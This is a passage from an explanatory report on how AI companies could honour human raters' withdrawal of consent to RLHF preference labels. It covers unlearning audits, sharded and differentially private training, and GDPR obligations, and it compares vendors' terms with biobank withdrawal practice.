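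By repeating this, the researchers calculate a lower limit on ε, the number that measures how far unlearning can differ from retraining. Two methods with mathematical guarantees passed, with very low limits. Gradient ascent and other methods without guarantees often had limits above 50. At that level, some result could be more than 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so a promise of similarity would be worthless. The test used images and Shakespeare's text, not preference labels. It can only disprove a claim, because a method that passes might still fail a stronger test.

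The same approach is much harder for a chatbot, because every comparison model would need its own run of reinforcement learning. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, a Google study of whether models reproduce their training text. A model can complete a line of code correctly because the line is easy to guess, so the researchers wanted to compare it with a control model that had never seen the example. Because training a new control for every example was too expensive, they used a single control that had seen none of them. They found that the final model was unlikely to reproduce text from the reward model's training data. But a rater's choices can influence a chatbot without the chatbot repeating any text, so an auditor would probably have to rely on the reward model's training records.

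### Markers planted by raters

Contributors can make membership tests more reliable by planting random data in advance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it checks how familiar the real number seems to a model compared with all the other numbers it might have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the chance that the real number ranks among the top k is at most

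k / (number of possibilities)

The probability that a number ranks first among a billion by chance is one in a billion. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

A rater who only clicks cannot add a number to the data, but could make 100 choices by tossing a coin. If the company never trained on them, each would have a 50% chance of matching the reward model's preference, however good the model is. The chance of 62 or more matches would be only about 1%. The rater could also compare the number of matches before and after the removal. A fall from 75 to about 50 would clearly show that something had changed. If only 25 matched afterwards, the company probably trained the model to prefer the opposite of the rater's choices.

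However, about half of the tosses will go against the rater's real opinion, so a rater who makes 100 tosses would submit about 50 false judgements. That would make the reward model slightly worse, and the rater would risk failing the vendor's quality checks. Tossing a coin only when two answers seem equally good would be more honest, particularly on a form with no option for a tie. Even then, the rater would have to keep records of the tasks, which a contract may forbid, and would need someone with access to the reward model to run the test.

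The company or an auditor could plant the markers instead, using extra random labels that nobody mistakes for a rater's opinion. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can game such checks. A company that knows which labels are markers could remove only those. Raters who write text can also check whether a chatbot repeats a long passage of theirs word for word, which is strong evidence that the developer used it.

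### When checking exposes the rater

Comparing a model before and after a deletion can reveal a rater's choices as well as deleted text, even when the company retrains exactly. In the 100-comparison example, suppose somebody knows that the model learned from 100 votes before the withdrawal and 90 afterwards. They can then calculate that the first gap corresponds to 60 votes for A and the second, 0.223, to 50. The departed rater must therefore have cast ten votes, all for A, which nobody could infer from either model alone.

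Real models are much noisier, but Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which access to both versions made membership inference more successful. A company that publishes both versions to prove it honoured a withdrawal could therefore harm the person it meant to protect. Showing the versions only to an auditor bound by confidentiality would be safer.

Most of these tests also require the withdrawn labels, which the company is supposed to erase. If it deletes them before the audit, nobody can calculate the model's loss on them or train comparison models that include them. The company would have to finish the audit before the erasure deadline, usually one month after the request, or the rater would have to agree to let the auditor keep a sealed copy for longer.

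## Can training be set up so that withdrawal is easy to honour?

Removing a rater's influence is hard partly because of choices the company made before training, such as mixing everyone's labels in one model and building each new chatbot on the last. A company that expects withdrawals can choose differently. It first has to record who gave each label, because otherwise it cannot tell which ones to leave out.

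### Keeping the link between rater and label

To honour a withdrawal, the AI company has to trace the rater's name to a code, the code to a set of labels, and the labels to every model trained with them. The vendor would hold the name, while the AI company would store the code with each label and record which codes' labels were used in each training run and which model the run started from.

Keeping the rater's code is in tension with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which allows a company to keep only the personal data its purpose requires. Training an ordinary reward model doesn't need the code, so once the vendor has paid the rater and checked the work, the code may have no use except to let the rater withdraw.

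The European Union (2016) addressed this conflict in Article 11 of the GDPR. A company that doesn't need to identify people has no duty to keep or collect extra information solely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies the missing information. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the article as an expression of data minimisation, under which companies may not use the GDPR as an excuse to collect more data than they need. The wording only removes a duty to keep such information, though Grasshoff and colleagues go further than the IAPP and read it as a ban. A company that has promised to remove departing raters' labels seems to have a good reason to keep the codes.

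Article 11 does not remove the right to withdraw consent, which is in Article 7(3). A company that has deleted its codes must therefore still stop using the labels of a rater who withdraws, even though it can't tell which they are. It must also make withdrawing as easy as consenting. A rater who consented with one click could fairly object to having to reconstruct six weeks of tasks to withdraw. The company's best answer would be that the labels are now anonymous, which it would have to prove.

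The CNIL is more lenient. In its view, a company need not keep identifying data just so that people can withdraw, provided it told them this before they consented. This seems reasonable for a chatbot user who presses thumbs-up once. It is harder to accept for a contractor with thousands of labels, because Article 7(3) has no exception for people who agreed in advance to give up the right in practice. The CNIL adds that a company which can't identify people need not keep its training data to answer their requests. But if it doesn't keep the data, it can't retrain the model on everyone else's labels.

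A company could let raters withdraw their labels without linking those labels to names. The CNIL notes that people can identify themselves with a pseudonym, and it recommends that companies plan for this. A rater's device could generate a secret number and attach to each label a code computed from that number and the week, so that nobody could recover the number from the code. The company could not connect the codes to a name, or one week's labels to the next week's. To withdraw, a rater would recompute the codes and give them to the company, which would be impossible for a rater who had lost the number.

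Such codes would interfere with training methods that rely on linking each person's labels. The EDPB (2024) suggests safeguards against combining data by individual, but accepts that they may not suit a developer with a reasonable need to combine it. Making withdrawal easier could be such a need.

### Training on separate groups of raters

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. For a reward model it would work like this:

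1. Divide the raters into groups, keeping all of each rater's labels together.
2. Train a separate reward model on each group.
3. Within a group, add the labels in stages and save a copy of the model before each stage.
4. To score an answer, average the scores from all the models.

When a rater withdraws, the company retrains only the model for that rater's group, without the rater's labels, starting from the copy it saved before those labels were first used. The other models were never trained on them, so the result is exact unlearning.

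The company has to divide the data by rater. If it assigned labels to 20 groups at random, a rater with 500 labels would almost certainly have some in every group, and that rater's withdrawal would mean retraining all 20 models.

With 2,000 raters in 20 groups of 100, one withdrawal means retraining one model on the other 99 people's labels, a twentieth of the full work. Suppose ten random raters withdraw before the company next retrains. The chance that a given group loses nobody is about (19/20)¹⁰, or 60%, so the expected number of models to retrain is

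20 · (1 − (19/20)¹⁰) ≈ 8

After 60 raters (3%) withdraw, about 19 of the 20 models need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the advantage disappeared once the requests in a batch exceeded three times the number of groups.

Adding labels in stages saves less, on average at most a third of the remaining work for a single request. If each stage is a weekly batch, it saves nothing when the rater worked through the whole project, because that rater's labels are already in the first batch. The company would do better to group the labels by rater, so that each stage adds all the labels from a new set of raters.

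The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested classifiers for images and shopping records. On simple tasks, such as reading house numbers, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 groups. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, it fell by about 19 points from a baseline of 76%. On a different image test with ten groups, starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the loss to about four points. This result is probably the best guide to reward models, which also start from a trained model, but preference labels could behave differently.

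Specialists' judgments would lose the most influence. If the three cardiologists in the earlier example fall into different groups, 17 of the 20 models are trained without any cardiologist's choices but still supply most of the average score. With a small workforce, such as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, each group would have only two people, and a model trained on two people's choices is close to a profile of them.

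A company could reduce the work by putting the raters most likely to withdraw together in a few small groups. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this but warn that it could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to leave. A vendor would also have to do more profiling of raters to predict who will leave.

Gupta and colleagues show that the standard guarantee covers only requests that don't depend on the published models, so it excludes people who withdraw because of what a model does. They also show that a somewhat weaker guarantee can cover these people if the developer assigns data to each group independently of the others.

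Even without these difficulties, SISA would save little on a reward model. If a full training run costs $10, as estimated earlier, SISA would cut the cost of one withdrawal to about 50 cents. But 20 models would then have to score every answer during reinforcement learning, which could easily cost more than the company saved. The chatbot would also still carry the rater's influence until the company retrained it.

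### Limiting each rater's influence in advance

A company can also train so that no rater has much influence to remove. Rater-level differential privacy sets a limit before training begins. For every set R of possible results, it requires that

Pr[result in R with the rater's labels] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in R without them] + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. This resembles the definition of approximate unlearning, but the company meets the condition during training, before anyone has withdrawn.

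Much of the earlier work protects single labels, which gives a prolific rater very little. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 means that changing one label makes any result at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely. Changing a second label can multiply the probability by 1.1 again. For a rater with 1,000 labels, the limit is

ε = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

so some result could be e^100, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely with the rater's labels as without them. In practice, that is no limit at all.

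Strengthening the protection of each label doesn't solve the problem. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines randomised response, a method that flips some labels at random. To give a rater with m labels a total limit of ε, it keeps each true label with probability σ(ε/m). With 50 labels and an ε of 3, it keeps 51.5% of them, so the labels are barely more accurate than coin tosses. With ε fixed, the reward model gets worse as each rater contributes more labels.

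Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, adds noise to the training steps rather than to the labels. At each step, it draws a batch of raters and averages the gradients from each rater's labels into a single vector. It then checks whether most of these vectors lie close together, and stops training if they don't. It drops any rater whose vector lies near fewer than half of the others, always keeps those near at least two-thirds, and keeps the rest with a probability in between. It then averages the remaining vectors and adds random noise. Because these vectors are similar, a little noise is enough to hide any one of them.

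This method drops the raters who disagree with most of their colleagues, so it limits individual influence partly by ignoring unusual opinions. A developer who wanted to represent minority views would have to weigh that against the gain in privacy.

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on film reviews, with 2,500 raters giving ten labels each, and on summaries of online posts, with 1,800 raters giving 50 each. It did better than three other rater-level methods. For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with that of the model before preference training. With ε at 3, every method won less than half the time, so the private training had made the model worse. Raising ε to 8 increased AUP-RLHF's win rate on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39% to 63%.

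An ε of 8, the level where training helped, gives only a weak formal guarantee. If an observer starts with even odds on which of two versions of a rater's labels the developer used, they could become 99.97% sure, compared with 95% at an ε of 3. These are worst cases, and a real rater's influence is probably far smaller. Zhang and colleagues also treat the prompts and answers as public and protect only the choices. Their guarantee compares the model with one trained on different choices by the same rater, rather than with one trained without that rater.

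The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. With the total number of labels fixed and ε at 3, AUP-RLHF needed more noise when each rater supplied more labels, rising from 0.139 with five labels per rater to 0.461 with 50. A company that wants this protection should spread the work over many raters.

A large advantage of differential privacy over SISA is that the limit also applies to anything a developer makes from the reward model without going back to the labels, including the chatbot and any models derived from it. The limit fails if the labels also reach the chatbot by another route, such as direct preference optimisation.

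The privacy guarantee also weakens when labels are reused. Meta's September 2024 labels went into at least four reward models, and four training runs at an ε of 8 each would give a total ε of 32 by the simplest calculation. If 100 raters leave together, the limit on their joint influence is 100 times as loose as the limit on one rater's influence.

With differentially private training, the company caps each rater's influence on the model before the rater starts, and the model does not change when a rater withdraws. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that guaranteeing no influence would require setting ε, the parameter that controls the cap, to zero, and a model trained that way could not learn from its data.

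### Parts that a company can take out

Another approach is to store each contributor's influence in a separate part of the model and delete that part on request. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model this way for organisations that want to share data on their own terms. Each data owner trains an additional module beside the same public model, which stays frozen. The developer then joins the modules with a router, which selects the modules that process each piece of text. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and the matching row of the router.

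Shi and colleagues used seven datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. Deleting the module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. A smaller version with three modules had an average test score of 47.8. A model trained on all the data at once scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with the same amount.

This guarantee is most complete when the developer skips an optional step meant to improve the router. In that step, data owners pick public texts that resemble their private data, and the developer tunes all the router's rows together on those texts. The remaining rows would then seem to keep a faint trace of a dataset after its module is removed. Skipping the step lowered the score by about one point, to 46.7.

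Modules of this size suit organisations better than individuals. The seven added modules account for about 30 billion of the full model's 37 billion parameters. At that rate, giving each of 2,000 raters a module would take more than eight trillion parameters. But an AI company could give each data vendor a module and delete it if the vendor's contract ended.

Withdrawal is hardest to honour in the parts of a model that contributors share, such as the shared features in a reward model that stores a profile of each rater. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in recommender systems, where a record of a user choosing a product affects the numbers stored for both the user and the product. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) joins separately trained models by averaging some of their parameters. Developers who later remove one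 of the models can keep the old averages or use updated ones, and the paper recommends keeping the old ones unless they need perfect unlearning.

A reward model could avoid the problem by freezing everything that raters share. In the earlier formula r(x, y, u) = w(u) · φ(x, y), the developer would train the features φ on public data only and then fit each rater's weights w(u) to that person's labels alone. The company would score answers with the average weights of all n raters. Removing one rater would take a single calculation:

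new average = (n · old average − w(u)) / (n − 1)

If three raters have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for brevity, the average is 0.4. Removing the rater who strongly likes short answers lowers it to 0.15, exactly as if that person had never taken part. A reward model built this way is less capable, because its features cannot adapt to the labels and a few dozen choices are too few to fit thousands of weights. The CNIL observes that companies can apply people's rights directly where a model's parameters explicitly contain their data. Storing each rater's weights separately makes the data easy to delete, but it also gives the company a readable profile of every rater.

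### Waiting before training

The simplest way to avoid having to remove a label's influence from a trained model is to delay training on it. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights in time. It offers this as an additional safeguard for companies that rely on legitimate interest, alongside an unconditional opt-out, but companies that rely on consent can do the same. If a rater withdraws during this period, the company deletes their labels before training any model on them.

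A waiting period before training need not add much delay. When labels arrive weekly over six weeks, the first batch is already five weeks old when the last arrives. A two-week pause at the end would give every rater at least two weeks to withdraw. However, developers want labels on their chatbot's current answers, and a long wait would leave them with comparisons of answers that a newer chatbot no longer gives.

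A waiting period helps people who soon regret taking part, but not a rater who objects six months later to a product that did not exist when they did the work, or who has a dispute with the vendor over pay.

### Retraining on a schedule

For later withdrawals, a company can plan to replace its models at fixed intervals, as the CNIL allows, and leave out the labels of everyone who has withdrawn by then. If 500 of 2,000 raters withdrew at once, a company using SISA would have to retrain the model for every group, while a scheduled run would take slightly less compute than usual because it would have fewer labels to process.

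The schedule works only if each new model starts from one that the raters never influenced. The developer therefore has to save such a model, return to it each time, and repeat any training it would otherwise have built on.

The interval between releases is not the longest time that a rater may have to wait. A company has to fix its list of labels some time before it releases the model, and a rater who withdraws just after that date has to wait for the next release:

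longest wait = interval between releases + time from fixing the list to release

If a developer trains a new reward model every month and takes three days to train and test it, a rater who withdraws will wait at most about 34 days for a model trained without their data. If the developer releases a new chatbot every three months and takes three weeks to prepare it, the longest wait is nearly four months. If the chatbot contains the rater's personal data, that wait exceeds even the GDPR's extended deadline of three months. Releasing a new chatbot every two months would meet the deadline.

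### Cost, delay and strength of guarantee

| Measure | Main cost | Wait after withdrawing | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Older labels | None, if the rater withdraws in time | The labels never enter it | The labels never enter it |
| SISA, grouped by rater | Lower accuracy, and many models to run | The time to retrain one group's model | Exact removal | None until the company retrains it |
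| Rater-level differential privacy | Lower quality, and a need for many raters | None, because nothing changes | A limit on influence, without removal | The same limit, if labels reach it only through the reward model |
| Separate weights for each rater, with frozen features | Lower accuracy, and a stored profile of each rater | Almost none | Exact removal | None until the company retrains it |
| Separate module for each vendor | A larger model | Almost none | Exact removal of all the vendor's data | Exact removal, if the chatbot also has separate modules |
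| Scheduled retraining from a clean model | Repeated training | Up to the interval plus preparation time | Exact removal | Removal, except for effects on what later raters saw |

A waiting period and scheduled retraining work well together, and both use ordinary training methods. Suppose a company collects labels in February, leaves them unused in March, and trains a reward model for release on 1 April. It then releases a new reward model every month and a new chatbot every two months, starting on 1 May, with three weeks of preparation for each chatbot. A rater who withdraws in March influences neither model. If a rater withdraws on 12 April, the reward model released on 1 May excludes their labels, but they have just missed the deadline for that day's chatbot, so their labels influence the chatbot until 1 July. SISA could remove the labels from the reward model up to 19 days sooner, but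 they would still influence the chatbot until 1 July.

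## What do raters agree to today?

An AI company or data vendor could promise any of these measures in the terms that raters accept. Current terms set out in detail who owns a label and who may train on it, but contain very little about what happens to a trained model when a rater leaves.

### Ownership passes before payment

Raters for the Dutch data vendor Toloka (2026) accept terms of use that took effect on 9 January. Under these terms, a rater irrevocably assigns all rights in every annotation and label "upon creation". The customer that ordered the task becomes the owner unless the terms for that task name Toloka instead. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, closed to new customers in July 2026 but still serves existing ones. Under its undated *Participation Agreement*, whoever posts a task owns the result as soon as the worker finishes.

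HumanSignal makes data-labelling software and also hires contractors. Its undated terms give it ownership of the contractors' work, including any feedback they give on a task. They also give it a perpetual licence to anything a contractor already owned that the work depends on, including the right to "fine-tune and otherwise train models".

Toloka pays within 30 days of accepting the work, and may refuse to pay for work that doesn't meet the specification and can't be used. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk receive no payment for rejected work. Neither company's terms return ownership of unpaid work to the rater.

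One label can also train models at two companies. Scale AI is one of the largest vendors, and its standard customer contract, the *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), gives the customer ownership of the output but lets Scale AI use it to improve its own products, "including machine learning models". Amazon reserves a similar right. The sections on ownership and termination in Scale AI's agreement do not require a customer to delete a rater's labels on request, although a large customer may have negotiated different terms.

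All of this concerns property, and a single click is probably too slight for copyright to protect. Data-protection rights don't depend on who owns the data, so a company can own a label and still have to erase it under the GDPR.

Toloka and HumanSignal both make raters waive a right of "withdrawal". This refers to the moral right that some countries give authors to take a work back from the public. Waiving it cannot remove the right to withdraw consent under the GDPR. Toloka claims to own the logs it collects while people work, but only their non-personal elements. It does not make this distinction between property and personal data for labels.

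### What consent covers

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since 24 September 2025, applies to raters on its platforms Outlier and Remotasks. It lists the company's purposes for using personal information and the legal basis for each. The company relies on legitimate interest to develop and test improvements to "our and our Customers' products and services". It relies on contract or legal obligation for other purposes, and does not rely on consent for any.

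The policy nevertheless tells raters that they may withdraw any consent they have given. A rater who writes to withdraw consent to training may learn that there was no consent to withdraw. A helpful company would treat the message as an objection, but the rater would then need to give reasons.

Toloka's *Privacy & AI Transparency Notice* (2026), dated 23 November, is unusual in naming preference labels. On some coding projects, Toloka sends clients the names, email addresses and usernames of contributors when these appear in "task annotations and preference labels". Clients may use this information to train AI models. Toloka relies on its legitimate interest in delivering the work in its original form and in enabling the client's training. The notice does not cover what happens to a model trained on the labels if the contributor objects.

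Toloka does ask raters to consent to identity and background checks, but it may close the account of a rater who withdraws that consent. It also relies on consent when it uses photographs of raters' faces to check their identity, but it relies on legitimate interest when it uses them to catch people who open duplicate accounts. Withdrawing consent ends only the first use. Toloka keeps the image for the second use for five years after the account closes, even if the rater asks for deletion.

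A company could likewise rely on consent for one kind of training on labels and legitimate interest for another. That would be harder to challenge than switching to a new basis after a withdrawal, because the company would have announced both bases at the start. Raters who withdrew consent would still probably think their withdrawal covered more of the training than it did.

### What leaving achieves

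Scale AI promises to delete personal information once it no longer needs it for its listed purposes. If technical reasons prevent complete deletion, it will take measures to "prevent any further use of that information". Read literally, this promise could require more than GDPR regulators do. If a model had memorised a rater's labels and Scale AI could not remove them, the company would have to stop using the model. Scale AI almost certainly had backups and logs in mind, but its policy doesn't specify which systems the promise covers or mention trained models.

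Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated in July 2024, contained the same promise but described less sharing with customers. Outlier shared personal information with customers to show it had confirmed a rater's identity. Scale AI's newer policy also allows sharing to match raters with projects, and the details can include name, location, experience and qualifications. An AI company that receives these details will find it harder to argue that it holds only anonymous codes.

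The same is true of Toloka's coding projects. The "rater 4417" described earlier had a weak claim against an AI company that could not identify them, but a contributor whose name is in the client's files can send an objection or an erasure request directly to the client. That may be necessary, because Toloka leaves the retention period for such records to the client agreement, which a contributor would not normally see.

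The rater also has to know who the client is. They can ask Toloka, which must answer under the GDPR if it holds their personal data. But Toloka's terms make customers' identities confidential and require raters to keep them secret for five years after closing their accounts. This clause probably couldn't stop a rater from complaining to a regulator, but it might discourage them from trying.

HumanSignal's terms also require contractors who leave to return all confidential material, including their own work, and permanently delete any copies. A contractor who later wanted to test whether a reward model still reflects their choices would have no record of those choices.

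### Two requests on Prolific

Prolific, a British company, recruits paid participants for academic researchers and AI developers. Kirk and colleagues used it to recruit the people in PRISM. Its undated help page, *Data protection and privacy/GDPR*, tells participants how to have their data deleted through a support chatbot, but the request covers only the data Prolific holds. Studies normally run on outside websites, so Prolific doesn't see the answers, according to its page for researchers, *Data protection and privacy*. The researcher holds the labels and is a separate data controller.

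A participant who wants their labels removed therefore also has to ask the researcher, who knows them only by a 24-character code. Participants can message researchers under that code while they have an account, so they should write to the researcher first. Prolific closes accounts and deletes the data after 14 months without activity, with warnings at six and 12 months. After that, a participant who did not save the code may be unable to show which labels were theirs.

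Prolific tells researchers in *Participants' personal data* that information about participants "is still considered personal data" even if it may not directly identify anyone. This gives participants an advantage, because after EDPS v SRB a researcher with no realistic way of identifying them might have argued that the information was not personal data.

Prolific also asks for consent where the GDPR most clearly calls for it, which is to store answers about health, religion or politics in a participant's profile. Participants can withdraw consent by deleting the answers, but this presumably does not delete copies already in a researcher's files.

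### The thumbs-up button

An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train on conversations only if it had flagged them for a safety review, users had opted to share them, or users had "explicitly reported" them, for example through its feedback tools. Another archived version lists data that "users or crowd workers provide" among the company's training sources. Under terms like these, a user who presses thumbs-down to complain about an answer also makes the conversation available for training.

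In 2025, OpenAI similarly warned ChatGPT users on its help pages that if they gave feedback on one answer, the company could train on the whole conversation, even if they had opted out of training.

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer apps to choose whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, and feedback for five years. It told users that if they change their minds, it will leave their earlier chats out of future training runs, but the data will stay in runs already under way and in models already trained. This policy of prospective exclusion is clearer than any of the vendors' answers, but it does not distinguish reward models, which would take little compute to retrain, from chatbots.

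Under Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app, users who deleted their history did not delete conversations that human reviewers had read, or related data such as feedback. Google kept this data for up to three years, and deletion did not remove it because Google had separated the reviewed copies from users' accounts.

OpenAI's users also have a general right to withdraw consent, but only "where we rely on consent as the legal basis", according to wording recorded in March by ConductAtlas' *Right to Withdraw Consent* (2026). A user would first have to find out whether OpenAI relies on consent for feedback. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, counts this type of clause on 277 of 343 platforms. Kling AI, a video generator, tells users more openly than most that after a withdrawal it may continue processing their data as far as the law and its own policy permit.

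Some companies include a sentence about data processed before consent was withdrawn. Under Scale AI's general policy, which is separate from its policy for raters, withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing (ConductAtlas, *Right to withdraw consent at any time*, 2026). This restates Article 7(3), but a rater could wrongly take it to mean that models already trained are exempt from any obligation.

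### Open licences

Research projects often set a deadline for withdrawal because they cannot recall a dataset after publishing it. The OpenAssistant volunteers' data is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the text PRISM's participants wrote is public under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence. In 2023 the team behind Arena published 33,000 conversations with users' votes and released the users' prompts under CC BY 4.0.

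Both licences are irrevocable. A publisher can take its own copy offline, but anyone who has already downloaded the data may keep using and sharing it if they follow the licence. If a participant withdraws a year later, the publisher can leave their data out of the next version, but it will remain in every copy of the first.

However, an open licence deals with copyright, and CC BY 4.0 expressly does not license privacy rights. Someone who downloads a dataset and can identify a participant still needs their own legal basis under the GDPR. The participant can object or ask for erasure, but in practice would first have to find whoever downloaded the dataset.

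The format of a release can make withdrawal even harder. OpenAssistant published each message's ratings as an average with a count of raters, so individual ratings aren't listed separately. If three people rate a message 1, 0.5 and 0, the published average is 0.5. If the third person withdraws, the publisher can release a corrected average of 0.75 from two raters. But anyone with both versions can multiply each average by its count, get 1.5 both times, and work out that the withdrawn rating was 0.

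### The terms side by side

The table shows what each set of terms provides for a rater who leaves. Data-protection law may give the rater more.

| Terms | Stored labels | Future training | Existing reward models | Existing chatbots | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and Outlier | Deleted when no longer needed, or blocked from further use | Rater may object, depending on local law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Customers own the output |
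| Toloka, coding projects | Kept as the client agreement provides | Rater may object, and Toloka may refuse on compelling grounds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Clients receive names and may train on the data |
| HumanSignal | Owned by HumanSignal | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Customers may receive the work |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Owned by whoever posted the task, and Amazon may keep them | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Amazon's affiliates may benefit too |
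| Prolific | Held by the researcher | Up to the researcher | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Researchers answer for their own compliance |
| Anthropic's consumer apps, 2025 | Feedback kept for five years | Earlier chats left out after the user opts out | Unchanged | Unchanged | Anthropic does not sell the data |
| Open datasets | Publisher can delete its own copy | Allowed for anyone with a copy | No change required | No change required | Licence cannot be revoked |

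### Complaints about pay

Raters' public complaints have mostly been about money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over around three days. The worker had earned roughly $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

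Someone in that position might want the labels deleted as much as they want the money. Contract terms like Toloka's would give them no claim to the labels, so a data-protection request may be their only way to keep the labels out of future training. Even then, the vendor could keep the labels as evidence in the pay dispute.

No court or regulator seems to have published a ruling on a rater's request to erase preference labels. Regulators have also paid little attention to raters' own data. In announcing its guidance on data annotation, the CNIL (2025) called annotation crucial to a model's quality and to protecting individuals' rights but did not mention the annotators' own data.

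Arbitration may keep some disputes private. HumanSignal's contractors agree to bring most claims individually before a private arbitrator, whose ruling stays confidential. If 75 or more people with similar claims and the same lawyers file within 90 days, the arbitration service handles the claims in batches of up to 75. The 500 raters in the earlier walkout would need seven batches, and raters outside a batch would not learn how the arbitrator ruled in it. Contractors may still complain to government agencies. In the EU, a rater can complain to a data-protection authority, and the Dutch authority would normally lead the handling of a complaint about Toloka.

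## What should consent terms promise?

Raters may withdraw because they want to protect their privacy, control who uses their work, or put pressure on an employer, or because they object to the product. Consent terms that satisfy one rater may be useless to another.

### Reasons for leaving

No published survey seems to have asked raters why they would withdraw. The closest evidence comes from biobanks, which store people's tissue samples and health data for research. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* lists possible reasons, including a security breach, a scandal, burdensome requests and negative reactions from peers. In that survey, 62.6% of patients wanted the right to withdraw at any time. *If you give them your little finger* reports group interviews with people who had stayed in a biobank and people who had left. Both groups worried about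 new uses of their material, but those who left no longer trusted the biobank to manage those uses. Similarly, a rater might be happy to improve a homework helper but withdraw after learning that a military contractor has bought the labels.

A rater worried about privacy needs the company to delete the stored labels and any profile linked to them, and to check whether its models have memorised the rater's choices. If the models haven't, retraining them adds little privacy and could even reduce it if outsiders can compare the old and new models.

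Someone who wants control over their work needs the company to stop training on the labels and to pass the request on to everyone who received them. Terms that limit how the labels may be used might prevent many of these withdrawals. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million volunteers, shares data only for health research in the public interest. A rater who assigns all rights in a label has no similar assurance about how it will be used.

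A rater who thinks the chatbot is harmful makes the most demanding request, because only retraining the chatbot itself would remove their influence. Even that may disappoint them, since the product would continue without them. If they mainly want to stop contributing, ending future use of their data may be enough.

Raters in a pay dispute want to put pressure on the company. One person's withdrawal puts very little pressure on it, so they would have to withdraw together. They need better pay or a fair way to settle the dispute, and deleting labels gives them neither unless the company responds to the pressure.

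### What medical research does

Medical research has dealt with withdrawal for much longer than AI companies have. In *The evolution of withdrawal*, Melham, Moraia and colleagues (2014) trace the right back to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code let people end an experiment only if continuing seemed physically or mentally impossible for them. Later codes let participants leave at any time without reprisal, and Holm, whom they quote, calls the right "unconditional". Biobank research carries no risk of "direct physical harm", a phrase they take from Eriksson and Helgesson, and has no procedure to stop, so withdrawing means preventing future use of samples and data the biobank already has.

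UK Biobank offers three levels:

- No further contact: it stops contacting the participant but keeps using their data and collecting new health records.
- No further access: it also stops collecting new information, but researchers can still use what it already holds.
- No further use: it destroys the samples and information, so researchers can no longer use them.

The last level resembles prospective exclusion. According to Melham and colleagues, UK Biobank also warns participants that it may not be able to trace every leftover sample, that it keeps some information for audits, and that it cannot remove data from completed analyses. The short description on its website omits these limits. The British health programme Our Future Health handles this better in *How can I leave the programme?*, which explains full withdrawal and its limits in the same paragraph.

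UK Biobank can also enforce withdrawals, because researchers analyse its data on an online platform. The platform's operator began enforcing them in April 2026, according to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*. After at least two weeks' notice, a project loses access to shared files that include a withdrawn participant's data until its researchers complete an update. A data vendor could do the same if its customers trained on its platform instead of downloading the labels.

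American research rules are less generous to people who withdraw. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, lets researchers keep and analyse data they collected before someone withdrew, even if it identifies the person, provided the analysis falls within the approved plan. They may delete the data if the participant asks. In drug trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, researchers must keep the data. *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, from the University of Utah's ethics review board (IRB), tells researchers that their consent forms must not offer to remove it.

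The FDA has a good reason for that rule. Suppose 200 people take a new drug and 40 have serious side effects. If 30 of those 40 left and took their data with them, the side-effect rate would appear to fall from 20% to about 6%, and doctors might prescribe a dangerous drug. Losing raters' labels can skew a reward model too, but a company can usually hire other people to judge the same answers. The FDA rule is therefore a weak argument for keeping a rater's labels. A more useful model for AI companies is the HHS recommendation that researchers tell people before they join whether their data will stay in the study if they leave.

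The comparison with biobanks also has a limit. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes a departing participant's data but lets ongoing projects keep their copies, so that research partners can plan with confidence. Those projects eventually finish, whereas a company could keep a reward model in service indefinitely. A company that adopts the biobanks' rule should therefore also say when it will retire the model.

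### Does a right to stop include a right to take data back?

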